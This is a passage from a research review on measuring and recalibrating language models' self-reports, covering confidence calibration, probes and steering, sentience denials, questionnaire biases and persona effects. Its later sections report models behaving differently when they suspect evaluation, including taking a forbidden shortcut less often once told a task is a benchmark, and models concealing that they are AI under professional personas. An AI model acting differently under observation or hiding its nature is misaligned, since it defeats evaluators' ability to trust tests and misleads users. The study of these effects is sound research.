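Recalibration has worked well on new questions from the same source. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) covers the most recent models to be recalibrated, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The models read up to 16 experimental results and stated the probability that a biological hypothesis was true. Half the hypotheses were true, but both models gave probabilities that were too low on average, so they scored no better than someone who always answered 50%, although they ranked the hypotheses fairly well. Platt scaling brought their calibration close to that of a model the researchers had trained for the task. It did not change the ranking, and AUROC stayed at 0.75 for Opus 5 and 0.74 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

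The table gives results for smaller models. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) covers questions about medical images, and *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) covers general knowledge. All the corrections use Platt scaling.

| Study | Model and task | Error before | Error after | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* | Average of models with 7–8 billion parameters, closed questions | 0.243 | 0.038 | not given |
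| *Wired for Overconfidence* | Llama 3.2 3B, general knowledge | 0.568 | 0.008 | not given |
| Shen | Qwen2.5 14B, common misconceptions | 0.129 | 0.071 | 0.63 |
| Shen | Gemma 3 1B, school science | 0.687 | 0.030 | 0.52 |

### What recalibration leaves unchanged

The correction in the last row of the table succeeds by only one measure. Gemma's confidence barely distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones (AUROC 0.52), so the correction mostly replaces high confidence values with values near 25%, the model's overall accuracy, which the researcher already knew from grading the answers.

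Recalibration can't improve discrimination because it keeps the answers in the same order. In the worked example, the AUROC is 0.65 both before and after Platt scaling. The researcher learns that about 140 of the 400 answers at "90%" are wrong, but not which ones. Isotonic regression can lose information by merging confidence levels. In Shen's study, it reduced an average of 20 distinct levels to about five.

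Correction also helps little when a model states 95% confidence for nearly every answer, because those answers will still share a single value afterward. In Dai and Wang's data, each model's three most common confidence values made up between 78% and 92% of those it stated.

Changing how models are asked for their confidence could help in cases where adjusting the scores afterward can't. Dai and Wang report that confidence ratings were more informative on a scale from 0 to 20 than on one from 0 to 100. They measured this by the ratio of meta-*d*′ to *d*′, where meta-*d*′ is the sensitivity an ideal respondent would need to produce the same confidence ratings. A ratio of 1 means the ratings use all the information behind the answers. Switching to the 0 to 20 scale raised the ratio from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.74 to 0.79 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

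These gains are small, and the measure may not suit the tasks. Cacioli points out that meta-*d*′ requires two-way choices, whereas Dai and Wang used multiple-choice questions and open mathematics problems. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, did use two-way choices, such as whether a sentence was positive or negative. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Medium had ratios between 0.5 and 1, so their confidence reflected much, but not all, of the available information.

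### Moving a correction to a new subject or prompt

The same stated confidence can correspond to very different accuracy on different subjects. Shen fitted separate corrections to Qwen2.5 7B's stated confidence on school science and on questions about common misconceptions. The corrections turn "90%" into about 91% on science and 56% on misconceptions, so using either one on the other subject would put a "90%" answer off by about 35 points.

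Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, applied corrections fitted on one task to another, using eight tasks that included mathematics, coding and summarization. Their models estimated the probability that another model's answer was right, but the correction works the same way for self-reports. Platt scaling fitted on one task made the probabilities worse on another in 34% of 448 transfers. Temperature scaling fitted on 16 marked answers from the new task made them worse in only 9%.

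Corrections transferred from another task may be riskier for better models, which have less error to remove. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, transferred Platt scaling worsened the Brier score by 0.052 on average, while fitting it on 16 answers from the new task improved the score by the same amount. This result comes from only one model, with 40 questions per task.

Other evidence on transferring corrections is more favourable. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) reports that Platt scaling fitted on any one of three datasets improved calibration on the other two. Afrin and Shihab also got better results by fitting a single temperature to all the other tasks pooled together, although this still did harm in 17% of transfers. A correction fitted on one subject can work on another if the model is overconfident to a similar degree on both, but checking this requires some marked answers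 from the new subject.

A change of prompt can cause the same problem. Shen reworded the prompt for three models and found that they remained about as overconfident as before. But when Igoe and colleagues told models to start from a probability of 50%, calibration improved slightly and discrimination got worse, so a correction fitted to the original prompt would no longer have matched the answers.

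### Do models use internal signals of certainty?

A model's stated confidence may leave out information the model has. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) tests for such information without asking for a confidence rating. In its Delegate Game, a model either answers each question or delegates it to a teammate, with the goal of maximizing the team's correct answers. A model that can detect its own uncertainty should delegate the questions it would get wrong.

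To some extent, many of the models chose to answer questions they had got right earlier and delegate the ones they had got wrong. After adjusting for visible signs of difficulty, such as topic and question length, Ackerman found correlations of up to 0.3 between a model's choice to answer and whether it had got the question right earlier. Some models also returned the probabilities they assigned to each answer option, and a more even spread of these probabilities correlated with delegating at up to nearly 0.5. The models can't access these probabilities directly, so they may be using an earlier internal signal related to them.

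Thresholds mattered here too, because a model can detect its uncertainty and still delegate too often or too rarely. GPT-5 was especially reluctant to delegate, even to a very accurate teammate. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the same experiments, found that Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too often, while GPT-4.1 answered too often.

Ackerman's result is more positive than Moran and Whiting's, but the two are compatible. Ackerman's effects are small and vary between question sets, and adjusting for a few visible signs of difficulty doesn't rule out others. Moran and Whiting also found that models generate information they don't use. On three of the six benchmarks, a simple classifier that read a model's reasoning about whether it could answer did better than the typical model's own yes-or-no replies.

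*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) found a similar loss in models trained to describe the internal activity of other networks. The probabilities these models assigned to five confidence labels, such as "very high", separated right answers from wrong ones better than the confidence numbers they wrote down. So reading a model's confidence in a different way can sometimes help when its written numbers are too uninformative for recalibration to work.

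### Reports with no answer key

Recalibration works as well as it does because researchers can get as many marked answers as they need, and because models tend to repeat the same errors on similar questions. If the errors change, a new batch of marked answers will reveal it. (An answer key does assume that the model is trying, since one that fails questions on purpose will look more overconfident than it is.)

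Neither advantage carries over to a question such as "Do you feel pain?" Such questions have no answer key, so a researcher would have to borrow a correction fitted on another subject. Afrin and Shihab prove that no method can guarantee calibration here without further assumptions. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in every answer on a new subject. Without a key, the researcher can't tell whether 25% or 75% of the answers are right, so any single corrected number will be at least 25 points off in one of those cases.

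There is also little reason to expect similar errors in a model's reports about its feelings. A model can estimate fairly well whether it will answer a trivia question correctly by recognizing which questions are hard for everyone, but that skill doesn't help it judge whether it feels pain, and post-training may have shaped its answers about feelings separately. If a model put the chance that it feels pain at 2%, the logistic curve from the worked example would change this to 6%, and nobody could check whether that was closer to the truth.

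## Self-reports compared with a model's internal activity

Researchers can't check a model's answer to "Do you feel pain?" against a known correct answer, but they can examine the model's internal activity while it responds. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them from one layer of its network to the next. If a pattern in these numbers tracks a state such as happiness, researchers can compare it with the model's self-reports of happiness.

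### Probes and steering

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations. To build one for happiness, they might have a model answer the same questions in a happy and a sad tone, average the activations for each tone, and subtract the sad average from the happy one. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but suppose each had only two, and the averages were (3, 1) for happy answers and (1, 2) for sad ones. The difference would be (2, −1). To score a new activation, researchers multiply each of its numbers by the matching number in the difference and add the results. The happy average scores 5 and the sad average scores 0, so an activation of (2.5, 1), which scores 4, is closer to the happy average.

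Steering means adding such a difference to the activations while the model runs. In the example, adding (2, −1) to the sad average gives the happy average. Steering tests whether a pattern affects what the model does, whereas a probe can show only that the pattern accompanies happy text. If steering towards happiness raises a model's self-rating, the rating depends at least partly on that pattern.

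### Ratings of mood during a conversation

*Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) compared probes with self-ratings of wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Gemini 2.5 Flash played the user in 100 ten-turn conversations with each model, on topics such as sourdough baking or a rejected job application.

After every turn, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy to rate, for example, how happy it was right now from 0 to 9. Because they asked only in copies, no rating could influence a later one. They read the probe during the model's last response before the question, and again as the model began to answer.

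| State | Change in rating, turn 1 to 10 (points) | Change in probe before the question (standard deviations) | Association of rating with probe before the question | Association of rating with probe after the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | +0.70 | −0.63 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Interest | +0.86 | −0.51 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Focus | +0.46 | −0.33 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Impulsivity | +0.30 | +0.64 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

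Each association is the change in the rating, in standard deviations, per standard deviation of the probe score, after removing the average trend over the conversation. The associations are averages across the eight models.

On average, the models rated themselves happier, more interested and more focused as the conversations went on, while the probe readings for these states fell. With that trend removed, the ratings were almost unrelated to the probe readings from before the question. They were more clearly related to the readings from after it, at least for wellbeing and interest.

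These two states differ because asking the question changes the model's activations. After the question, the wellbeing probe was 2.8 standard deviations lower than at the start of the model's next ordinary reply, and the interest probe was 5.3 lower. A question about the length of the model's last response lowered both by about as much, so the drop did not occur because the question was about feelings. Asking the model how it had felt while writing its previous response raised the self-report's association with the earlier state by only 0.05 at most.

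The ratings depend on internal activity. When Martorell and Bianchi steered the models along a probe's direction, the rating moved the expected way in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and state, and the opposite way in two. But the ratings weren't specific to the state being rated. In six of the seven Llama and Gemma models, the rating of a state was on average more closely related to another state's probe than to that state's own probe. A model's rating of its own state was also related almost as strongly to its rating of the user's state as to its rating of "the assistant" in the third person.

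Part of this looks like a response style. The four ratings correlated positively with one another (0.23 on average), although the probe scores did not. A temporary preference for high or low numbers would produce this pattern. In larger models, the ratings correlated less with one another but were no more specific to the states they were meant to describe. Removing a shared preference for certain numbers would therefore probably not make the ratings much more accurate.

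Here too, the ratings contain little information that recalibration could use. For wellbeing, the best case, a rating one standard deviation above average would predict an earlier probe score only about 0.1 standard deviations above average, so nearly all the corrected ratings would be close to the mean.

An earlier version of the paper concluded that researchers could meaningfully query such states through self-reports. The October 2026 revision advises against using a self-report to measure a state unless someone has shown that it tracks the model's state before the question was asked. According to Martorell and Bianchi, Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 compared self-reports only with emotion probe readings taken after the question, and found at most moderate correlations for numeric ratings of sentiment.

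Martorell and Bianchi cite work by Kumaran and colleagues showing that a model computes its stated confidence from an internal state that forms while it is answering and persists until someone asks. If so, the state exists before the request, which may be one reason why confidence is easier to correct than mood.

### The written number and the average behind it

Before a model writes a digit, it assigns a probability to each possible digit. Suppose it gives 7 a probability of 0.6 and 8 a probability of 0.4. At a temperature of zero it writes 7, but the probability-weighted average is 7.4. If the probabilities later change to 0.9 for 7 and 0.1 for 6, it still writes 7, although the average has fallen to 6.9.

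Martorell and Bianchi compared the two kinds of reading on 32,000 answers. The table shows how each correlated with the probe after the question.

| State | Most probable digit | Digit sampled at random from the probabilities | Average digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Interest | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| Focus | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Impulsivity | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

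The average recovers information that a single written number leaves out, and it takes almost no extra computation when the probabilities are available. In preliminary experiments on 40 conversations, the most probable digit for focus was, on most turns, the same in every conversation, so the written answers could not have distinguished the conversations on those turns.

The average digit is the mean a researcher would get by sampling the answer thousands of times, so it removes rounding and sampling noise but not bias. The weak associations with the state before the question, 0.11 or less, already use the average digit.

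### Are models' denials of sentience sincere?

Kaiser and Enderby (2026) tested whether models that deny being conscious internally represent their denials as true in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models*. They used seven Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The main set was 51 yes-or-no questions, such as "Is it true that you have subjective experiences?" They also asked each question about humans and about language models in general, and added a negated version of each.

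They then trained classifiers to tell from a model's activations whether the true answer to a question was "yes". The training questions, such as whether humans can get bruises, had known answers, and the researchers kept only those the model answered correctly. A classifier trained only on these questions might instead learn to predict what the model is about to write. To prevent this, the researchers added copies of the questions with instructions always to answer "yes" or always to answer "no", so that the model's answer was often false.

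Of the three kinds of classifier tested, logistic regression was almost perfectly accurate on held-out questions. The other two reached about 90% at best and tended to follow the model's output when the model was told to answer falsely. The table therefore compares the model's probability of "yes" with the probability from logistic regression.

| Model | Humans: model's answer | Humans: classifier | Itself: model's answer | Itself: classifier |
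|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The models attributed consciousness to people and denied it of themselves, and the classifier gave no sign that the denials were insincere. On questions about emotions, both figures for the model itself were 0.03 or lower. When the researchers told Qwen3 32B to always answer "yes", it claimed to be sentient almost every time, but the classifier's probability stayed below 0.35. So the method can apparently detect a false answer when the model is instructed to give one.

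Exceptions included GPT-OSS 20B, which claimed most of the senses other than sight that the researchers asked about, such as smell. The models' written reasoning suggests that they sometimes took "you" in these questions to mean the user. Double negatives also confused them. In psychometric terms, some of the items were faulty, and a classifier cannot correct for a model misreading an item.

A sincere denial of consciousness can still be wrong, since a model may represent the denial as true only because post-training taught it that language models are not conscious. Plisiecki and colleagues describe attribution gating, a trained reluctance to claim distress. If gating produced these denials, it seems to have changed what the models represent as true as well as what they write, in which case researchers would have no suppressed answer to recover.

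### Suppressing features linked to deception

*Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (Berg et al., 2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion by changing a model's activations. Berg and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into separate features, to find six features of Llama 3.3 70B with labels such as "Tactical deception and misdirection methods". Some of the features concerned role play. The researchers first prompted the model to keep its attention on its own attention, then asked whether it was having any subjective experience.

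The model claimed experience in 96% of 50 trials when Berg and colleagues suppressed a random selection of its features for role play and deception, and in 16% when they amplified them. If the claims were a performance, suppressing these features should have made them rarer. Berg and colleagues suggest that the model may instead be role-playing when it denies having experiences.

The reasoning resembles that of the bogus pipeline, a method that the psychologists Edward Jones and Harold Sigall introduced in 1971. Researchers attach participants to an impressive machine and falsely convince them that it can detect their true attitudes. People who expect the machine to expose a lie have less reason to tell one, so they tend to admit to more prejudice and other disapproved attitudes. Like randomised response, the method changes only the respondent's motive to lie. In 1978, Quigley-Fernandez and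 Tedeschi checked the method against known facts, using students who had secretly received information about a test. The students were more likely to confess when they believed the machine could detect lies.

Unlike the bogus pipeline, which changes respondents' beliefs about being caught, steering changed the computation that produces Llama's answer. This could alter what the model represents as true as well as its willingness to report it. Kaiser and Enderby raise this objection, suggesting that the features may track compliance with post-training. Suppressing them would then give the model a new belief that it is sentient rather than expose a hidden one.

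Berg and colleagues anticipated a version of this. They applied the same steering while the model responded to requests for violent, sexual and other content that post-training discourages, and found little or no systematic change. This counts against the idea that steering loosens trained restrictions in general, but not against the idea that it specifically changes how the model describes itself.

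They also steered the model while it answered 817 questions about common misconceptions. Its truthfulness score was 0.44 with the features suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified. This is their best evidence that the features are related to honesty, but the gap could come largely from amplification making the answers worse, and 0.44 is far too low for a method of extracting the truth.

In the control prompts, the researchers asked about experience without first directing the model's attention to itself, and neither suppressing nor amplifying deception led the model to claim experience. If the model's ordinary denials were lies, suppressing deception should have changed them too. Berg and colleagues can reply that the reported state exists only during sustained self-reference, and Kaiser and Enderby accept that this could reconcile the two studies.

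The feature labels are another weak point. A label usually summarizes the text in which a feature is most active, and *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) distinguishes this from the effects of changing the feature. A feature that is active in stories about deceivers may not control whether the model deceives. Berg and colleagues also acknowledge that a model could imitate human descriptions of experience without representing this as role play. Suppressing role-play features would then leave the imitation intact.

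### Example answers from the wrong source

Researchers often put examples in a prompt to show a model how to answer. Konrad (2026), in *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models*, tested whether these examples can make a model's self-report differ from the state it is meant to describe.

Konrad steered three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters towards joy, anger, fear or calm and recorded their answers. The same models, without steering, then had to report what they would say if steered towards one of these states, such as joy. In one condition, the prompt also contained four answers that the model had given when steered towards a different state, such as anger. Konrad measured source pull, which is the report's word overlap with the wrong state's answers minus its overlap with the right state's answers.

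| Model | No examples | Wrong examples | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.025 | +0.030 | +0.055 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.022 | +0.044 | +0.066 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.012 | +0.114 | +0.126 |

In all three models, the report started slightly closer to the right state, and the wrong examples left it slightly closer to the wrong one. Answers from models that were actually being steered scored between −0.75 and −0.96, so the examples moved the reports by only about 6% to 14% of that distance.

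The pull also depended on how the examples were labeled, even when the example answers were the same. When the models first identified the examples as coming from the other state, the pull was no longer distinguishable from zero. When the prompt had the models misidentify the examples as coming from the right state, the pull was clearly positive in Gemma and Llama, but not in Qwen.

The scores without examples may be more informative. They are so close to zero that the reports barely resembled the right answers, although word overlap is a crude measure and would miss a good paraphrase. The task is also hypothetical, because an unsteered model has no joyful state to inspect and has to predict one. A poor prediction doesn't show that the model would misreport a state it was actually in.

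Anchoring vignettes also put examples in front of the respondent, so a model that reads about a fictional assistant and then rates itself may borrow from the description. Asking for the vignette ratings and the self-rating in separate conversations would avoid this.

### When the probe has the same bias

A probe's quality is limited by the examples used to train it. Martorell and Bianchi trained theirs on answers that the models wrote when told to sound, for instance, happy or sad. They accept that such a probe may measure the emotion a text expresses, and they cite evidence that emotion probes respond to the feelings of any character in the text. A rating and a probe could therefore agree only because both reflect the mood of the conversation.

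The training instructions may also explain part of the disturbance. The instructions for bored answers were to keep responses minimal and avoid detail, and the rating question asks for only a number. The probe may therefore register boredom when a model is preparing a one-digit reply, whatever the question is about. This would fit the large drop in the interest score after the question about length. The main finding still holds in a weaker form, since the ratings don't track the tone of the response just before the question.

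Kaiser and Enderby had to rule out a similar problem. Claude Sonnet 4.1, another language model, wrote most of their training questions, including those about what language models can and cannot do. Their classifier could have learned from these that the answer is usually "no" when a question attributes something human to a machine. They retrained it on questions about animals, cities and general knowledge, and the probability it assigned to Qwen3 32B being sentient hardly changed (0.08 against 0.09). This makes a biased training set an unlikely explanation for the low probability, but the classifier still has to generalize from factual questions to questions about experience, where nobody can check its accuracy.

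Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, designed a control for shared wording. In the experiments they re-examined, a model is given sentences with labels derived from its own activations and has to predict the labels of new sentences. It could succeed using only the sentences' meaning, because the labels follow it. They therefore shuffled the labels before training the probe, so that the probe still measured something real in the activations but no longer corresponded to the meaning. A model with access to its own activations should be able to predict this probe's labels too. According to Martorell and Bianchi, Singh and colleagues showed that classifiers given only the text can match several published introspection results.

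Researchers can avoid the labelling problem by planting a change in the model's activations, because they then know what the right report is, just as they do when they assign a persona. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a linear probe detected these changes well above chance, but the models' own reports did not. A model fine-tuned to report this kind of change was almost always right, even for changes in new directions. The activations therefore contained the information, but without training the models did not use it in their reports.

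A correct report of a planted change is limited evidence of introspection. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) points out that the change may leave an easily read trace, so a model could report it without any general ability to inspect its own computation. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) follows the researcher Jack Lindsey in setting four conditions for an introspective report. The report must be accurate, and it must depend causally on the state it describes. This dependence must be internal, so a model that infers its state by rereading its own output doesn't qualify. The report must also come from a representation of the state, not from a direct translation of the state into words.

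### Reports of experience

Even a report that met all four conditions would show only that the model describes its internal activity correctly. Suppose researchers found a happiness probe with none of these problems, and a model's ratings matched it perfectly on every turn. A system with no experience could produce the same match, much as a thermostat can display the correct temperature without feeling warm. Better scoring can't determine whether the pattern behind the probe involves any feeling, because that depends on what consciousness is.

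Kaiser and Enderby plan to run their classifiers on models that have received the self-referential prompts used by Berg and colleagues. If the classifiers classified the resulting claims of experience as true, this would be good evidence that the models were not role-playing. It would also mean that the same model sincerely denies being conscious after one prompt and sincerely affirms it after another. The classifiers could not show which answer was correct.

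## Distortion that changes with the setting

A prompt that changes a model's answers can also change how far those answers are from the truth. Suppose a model's true score for carefulness is 50 out of 100, and it rates itself 58 in a test. To correct for this, a researcher subtracts 8 from every later answer. In ordinary use the model rates itself 52, which the correction turns into 44. The distortion there was only 2 points, so the researcher has over-corrected by 6.

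Subtracting 8 points improves an answer only if the real distortion is more than 4 points. Distortion can occur without any intent to mislead, because the setting alone can change a model's answers.

### Measurement invariance

A questionnaire has measurement invariance across two settings if respondents with the same level of the trait have the same probability of giving each answer in both. Psychologists usually test this by fitting an equation to each item in each setting:

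answer = intercept + slope × trait + noise

To test invariance, researchers first check that the same items measure the same trait in both settings. They then require each item's slope to be equal across settings, and then its intercept. If either requirement makes the equations fit the data clearly worse, invariance fails at that step. Average scores from the two settings are comparable only if all three conditions hold.

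Suppose three items measure calmness, with slopes of 1, 1 and 0.5, and a group of models averages 3.0 on each item in ordinary use. If the averages during an evaluation are 3.8, 3.0 and 3.0, only the first item's average has risen, and the intercepts no longer match. Averages of 3.8, 3.8 and 3.4, however, are exactly what a real increase of 0.8 in calmness would produce, so the questionnaire passes the standard test even if the models have only started giving more flattering answers. The test can therefore miss social desirability bias, as balanced keying does.

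Researchers can isolate the effect of the setting more easily with models than with people. Job applicants and anonymous volunteers may answer differently because their personalities differ, but identical copies of one model can answer in both settings without remembering each other's answers. Any systematic difference between the copies' answers must come from the setting.

A model's self-reports could differ between settings because its behaviour differs. If a model behaves more carefully during tests, its higher rating of its own carefulness there is accurate. To find out, a researcher has to measure behaviour in both settings and compare the gap between self-report and behaviour in each. A correction developed in one setting carries over to the other only if that gap stays the same.

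### Recognizing a questionnaire

In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) varied the setting by changing how many questionnaire items each prompt contained. They gave eight models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches, with a new conversation for each batch. A single item gives little sign of a personality test, but several make the purpose obvious. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify a personality survey from five randomly chosen items more than 90% of the time.

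The table shows GPT-4's scores on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Trait | One question per prompt | Twenty questions per prompt | Shift in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | 1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | 1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | 0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | 1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | 1.11 |

Scores on all five traits moved in the desirable direction, by 1.20 standard deviations on average. The other models shifted the same way, and larger and newer ones tended to shift more. Going from one question to ten moved Llama 2's scores by 0.18 standard deviations and Llama 3's by 0.98.

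A longer batch also lets earlier answers influence later ones, which could shift scores even if the model doesn't recognize the test. Salecha and colleagues therefore told GPT-4 that it was completing a Big Five survey and asked only one question at a time. Its scores shifted about as much as when it received five questions together, so recognizing the survey seems to affect scores by itself.

Reverse coding reduced the shift but did not remove it. GPT-4's scores moved by 0.54 standard deviations when every item was reworded to be reverse-keyed, compared with 1.15 when every item was forward-keyed. If acquiescence explained the difference, the shift on the standard questionnaire, which mixes the two kinds, should have been between those values, but it was 1.22. The added negations may have made the items harder for the model to interpret or made the flattering answer less obvious.

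Salecha and colleagues had no criterion that could show that the single-question scores are the accurate ones. Most of those scores are close to 3, the middle of the scale, but a model with no particular view of itself might also score there. Meyer and colleagues also found most models near the midpoint, which may be partly because they presented every item in a fresh conversation.

These models are now outdated, and only one later study appears to have repeated the comparison with questionnaires. *Social Desirability Bias in Large Language Models Completing Health Screening Questionnaires* (O'Malley, 2026) tested four OpenAI models from 2024 on depression, anxiety, alcohol use and general lifestyle. Each model answered 100 times with the items presented separately and 100 times with the whole questionnaire in view. The models consistently gave healthier answers when they saw the whole questionnaire,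 and average depression and anxiety scores fell by up to 11.9 points.

Neither score can go below zero, so for a fall that large, at least one model must have averaged 11.9 or more when it saw the items separately. Clinicians commonly treat 10 as the threshold for moderate symptoms on both questionnaires, but a model that chose the middle of the scale for every item would also exceed it, scoring 13.5 for depression and 10.5 for anxiety. The fall could therefore mean that the model hid symptoms once it recognized the questionnaire, or that it stopped giving noncommittal answers.

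The pattern also differed between models. The smaller models shifted more on the mental health questionnaires, and the larger reasoning models shifted more on the lifestyle ones. A correction estimated on one model and topic could therefore be badly wrong for another model or topic, even among models from the same developer.

### The same question under different job titles

The question of where a model's expertise comes from has a known answer, at least in outline, because no language model has had a professional education. *When Models Fabricate Credentials* (Diep, 2025) measured how the answer changes with the profession a model is assigned. Diep gave sixteen open-weight models, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, six system prompts each, four of which assigned a profession. Each conversation had four questions, beginning with how the model had acquired its knowledge. Another model judged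 whether each of the 19,200 replies disclosed that the respondent was an AI.

| System prompt | Replies disclosing AI |
|---|---|
| AI assistant | 99.9% |
| None | 99.8% |
| Financial adviser | 60.1% |
| Small business owner | 34.3% |
| Classical musician | 26.7% |
| Neurosurgeon | 24.1% |

Models disclosed being an AI more than twice as often when prompted to act as a financial adviser than as a neurosurgeon, so an auditor who tested only the financial adviser would overestimate disclosure by the neurosurgeon. On the first question, 30% to 35% of replies as a financial adviser disclosed AI, compared with 3% to 4% as a neurosurgeon, and the gap in percentage points widened with further questions. Diep suggests that regulatory disclaimers in financial text may have taught the models to be more open in that field.

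Disclosure varied even more between models than between professions. Across the four professional personas, models' disclosure rates ranged from 2.8% to 73.6%, and model size predicted them poorly. One model with 14 billion parameters disclosed 61.4% of the time, and one with 70 billion only 4.1%. Moving from financial adviser to neurosurgeon lowered disclosure by 68 percentage points in Gemma 3 4B but by only 10 in Llama 3.1 8B, so no single adjustment for profession would work for both.

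The prompts did not tell the models to hide what they were, which is Diep's reply to the objection that they were just playing their assigned part. When Diep added "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" to the neurosurgeon prompt, disclosure rose from 23.7% to 65.8%, so most of the models could give the accurate answer in that role. A general instruction to prioritize honesty raised it only to 28.3%. Whether or not the original answers count as dishonest, the specific instruction changed the self-reports by 42 percentage points without changing what the models are.

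That sentence would not work as a general correction either. It took Mistral Small from 0.5% to 90.0%, but Llama 4 Scout fell from 13.0% to 5.0%. Diep tested it only on the neurosurgeon persona and did not include closed models. (In June 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, or AISI, released a benchmark called RealityTest that covers disclosure in five languages, in text and speech.)

### Equivalent prompts

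Even prompt changes with no social meaning can alter a self-report. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) adapted a 42-item wellbeing questionnaire that covers qualities such as autonomy and purpose in life, with half the items reverse-keyed. Three Claude models and one based on Llama 3.1 rated each statement in a separate call. They then repeated the questionnaire with small additions to the prompt. One was an instruction to put a flower emoji after every word, another was an unrelated dialogue placed before the question, and a third was an instruction to dislike cats.

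None of these should affect a stable level of wellbeing, but the models' answers were generally inconsistent across them. Some narrower kinds of consistency remained, so the variation was not purely random. Part of it is therefore a bias that depends on the prompt, which averaging more answers to the same prompt would not remove.

The Claude models' choices matched their stated preferences more consistently. Tagliabue and Dung first asked each model what it would like to talk about, then placed it in a virtual environment with four rooms of letters. One room had letters on its favourite topics, and the others had coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism. When Claude Opus 4 could explore freely, it began with its favourite topics in 9 of 10 sessions. Letters on those topics made up 42% of the letters it read, compared with the 25% expected from random choice. In other conditions, the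 researchers attached costs or rewards to the rooms. Stated and observed preferences correlated reliably overall, though more strongly in some models and conditions than in others.

The two results are compatible because measuring preferences by choices requires less invariance than measuring them by ratings. If a change of prompt raises a model's liking for every topic by one point, its ratings will be a point too high, but its favourite topic will stay the same.

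Tagliabue and Dung also had to leave out most of the models they tried, because many commercial ones refused to answer in up to 80–100% of attempts. The results therefore cover only models whose training lets them discuss their own wellbeing, and a correction fitted to those results has no obvious use for models that refuse.

### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness, in which a model recognizes or suspects that it is being tested, is now common in the most capable models. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that in 96% of runs in a pre-release test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

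A model that considers whether it is being tested doesn't always act differently as a result. Anthropic has looked for cases where it does, using tools that read a model's internal activity. In 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, a judge model linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. A correction would require knowing the size and direction of the effect on behaviour, and cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gave almost no estimate of either.

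Other experiments provide some estimates, although they concern behaviour and not self-reports:

- In a tentative test, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a task stating that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 then took a forbidden shortcut in 7% of runs instead of 34%. The same line barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1 (53% instead of 57%).
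- Anthropic weakened an internal signal of test awareness in an earlier Claude model. According to a system card quoted by Ivanov, in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, misaligned behaviour rose moderately, while random changes to the model's activity had much smaller effects.
- OpenAI compared six models' decisions in safety evaluations with similar decisions in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, report that all six did worse in the evaluations.

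The last result conflicts with the usual assumption that models behave better when they suspect a test. Hsu and Arnesen attribute it to what the models thought the test was for. The gaps were largest in models that most often guessed the wrong purpose. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose or a wrong one shifted its results substantially in opposite directions.

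This also helps explain the questionnaire studies. Salecha and colleagues specified that the test was a personality survey, and a full depression questionnaire makes its purpose obvious. Estimating one bias for "tests" and another for "ordinary use" may therefore be too coarse. Blandfort and Pawar's finding that denials can grow stronger once the question names the behaviour also suggests this.

This distortion need not involve a plan to deceive. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that after Claude Sonnet 4.5 was found to be much better than earlier models at noticing tests, Anthropic's researchers concluded that its good behaviour under observation was not malicious. People also tend to behave better when they think someone is watching.

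Correction is difficult because researchers usually have a criterion only inside a test, and the test can also change the behavior that serves as the criterion. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 5% of test runs but estimates that it does so in 3%, so researchers add 2 percentage points to its estimate. In ordinary use, the model breaks the rule 20% of the time and still estimates 3%. The corrected figure is 5%, which is 15 points too low, and more tests of the same kind would seem to confirm the correction.

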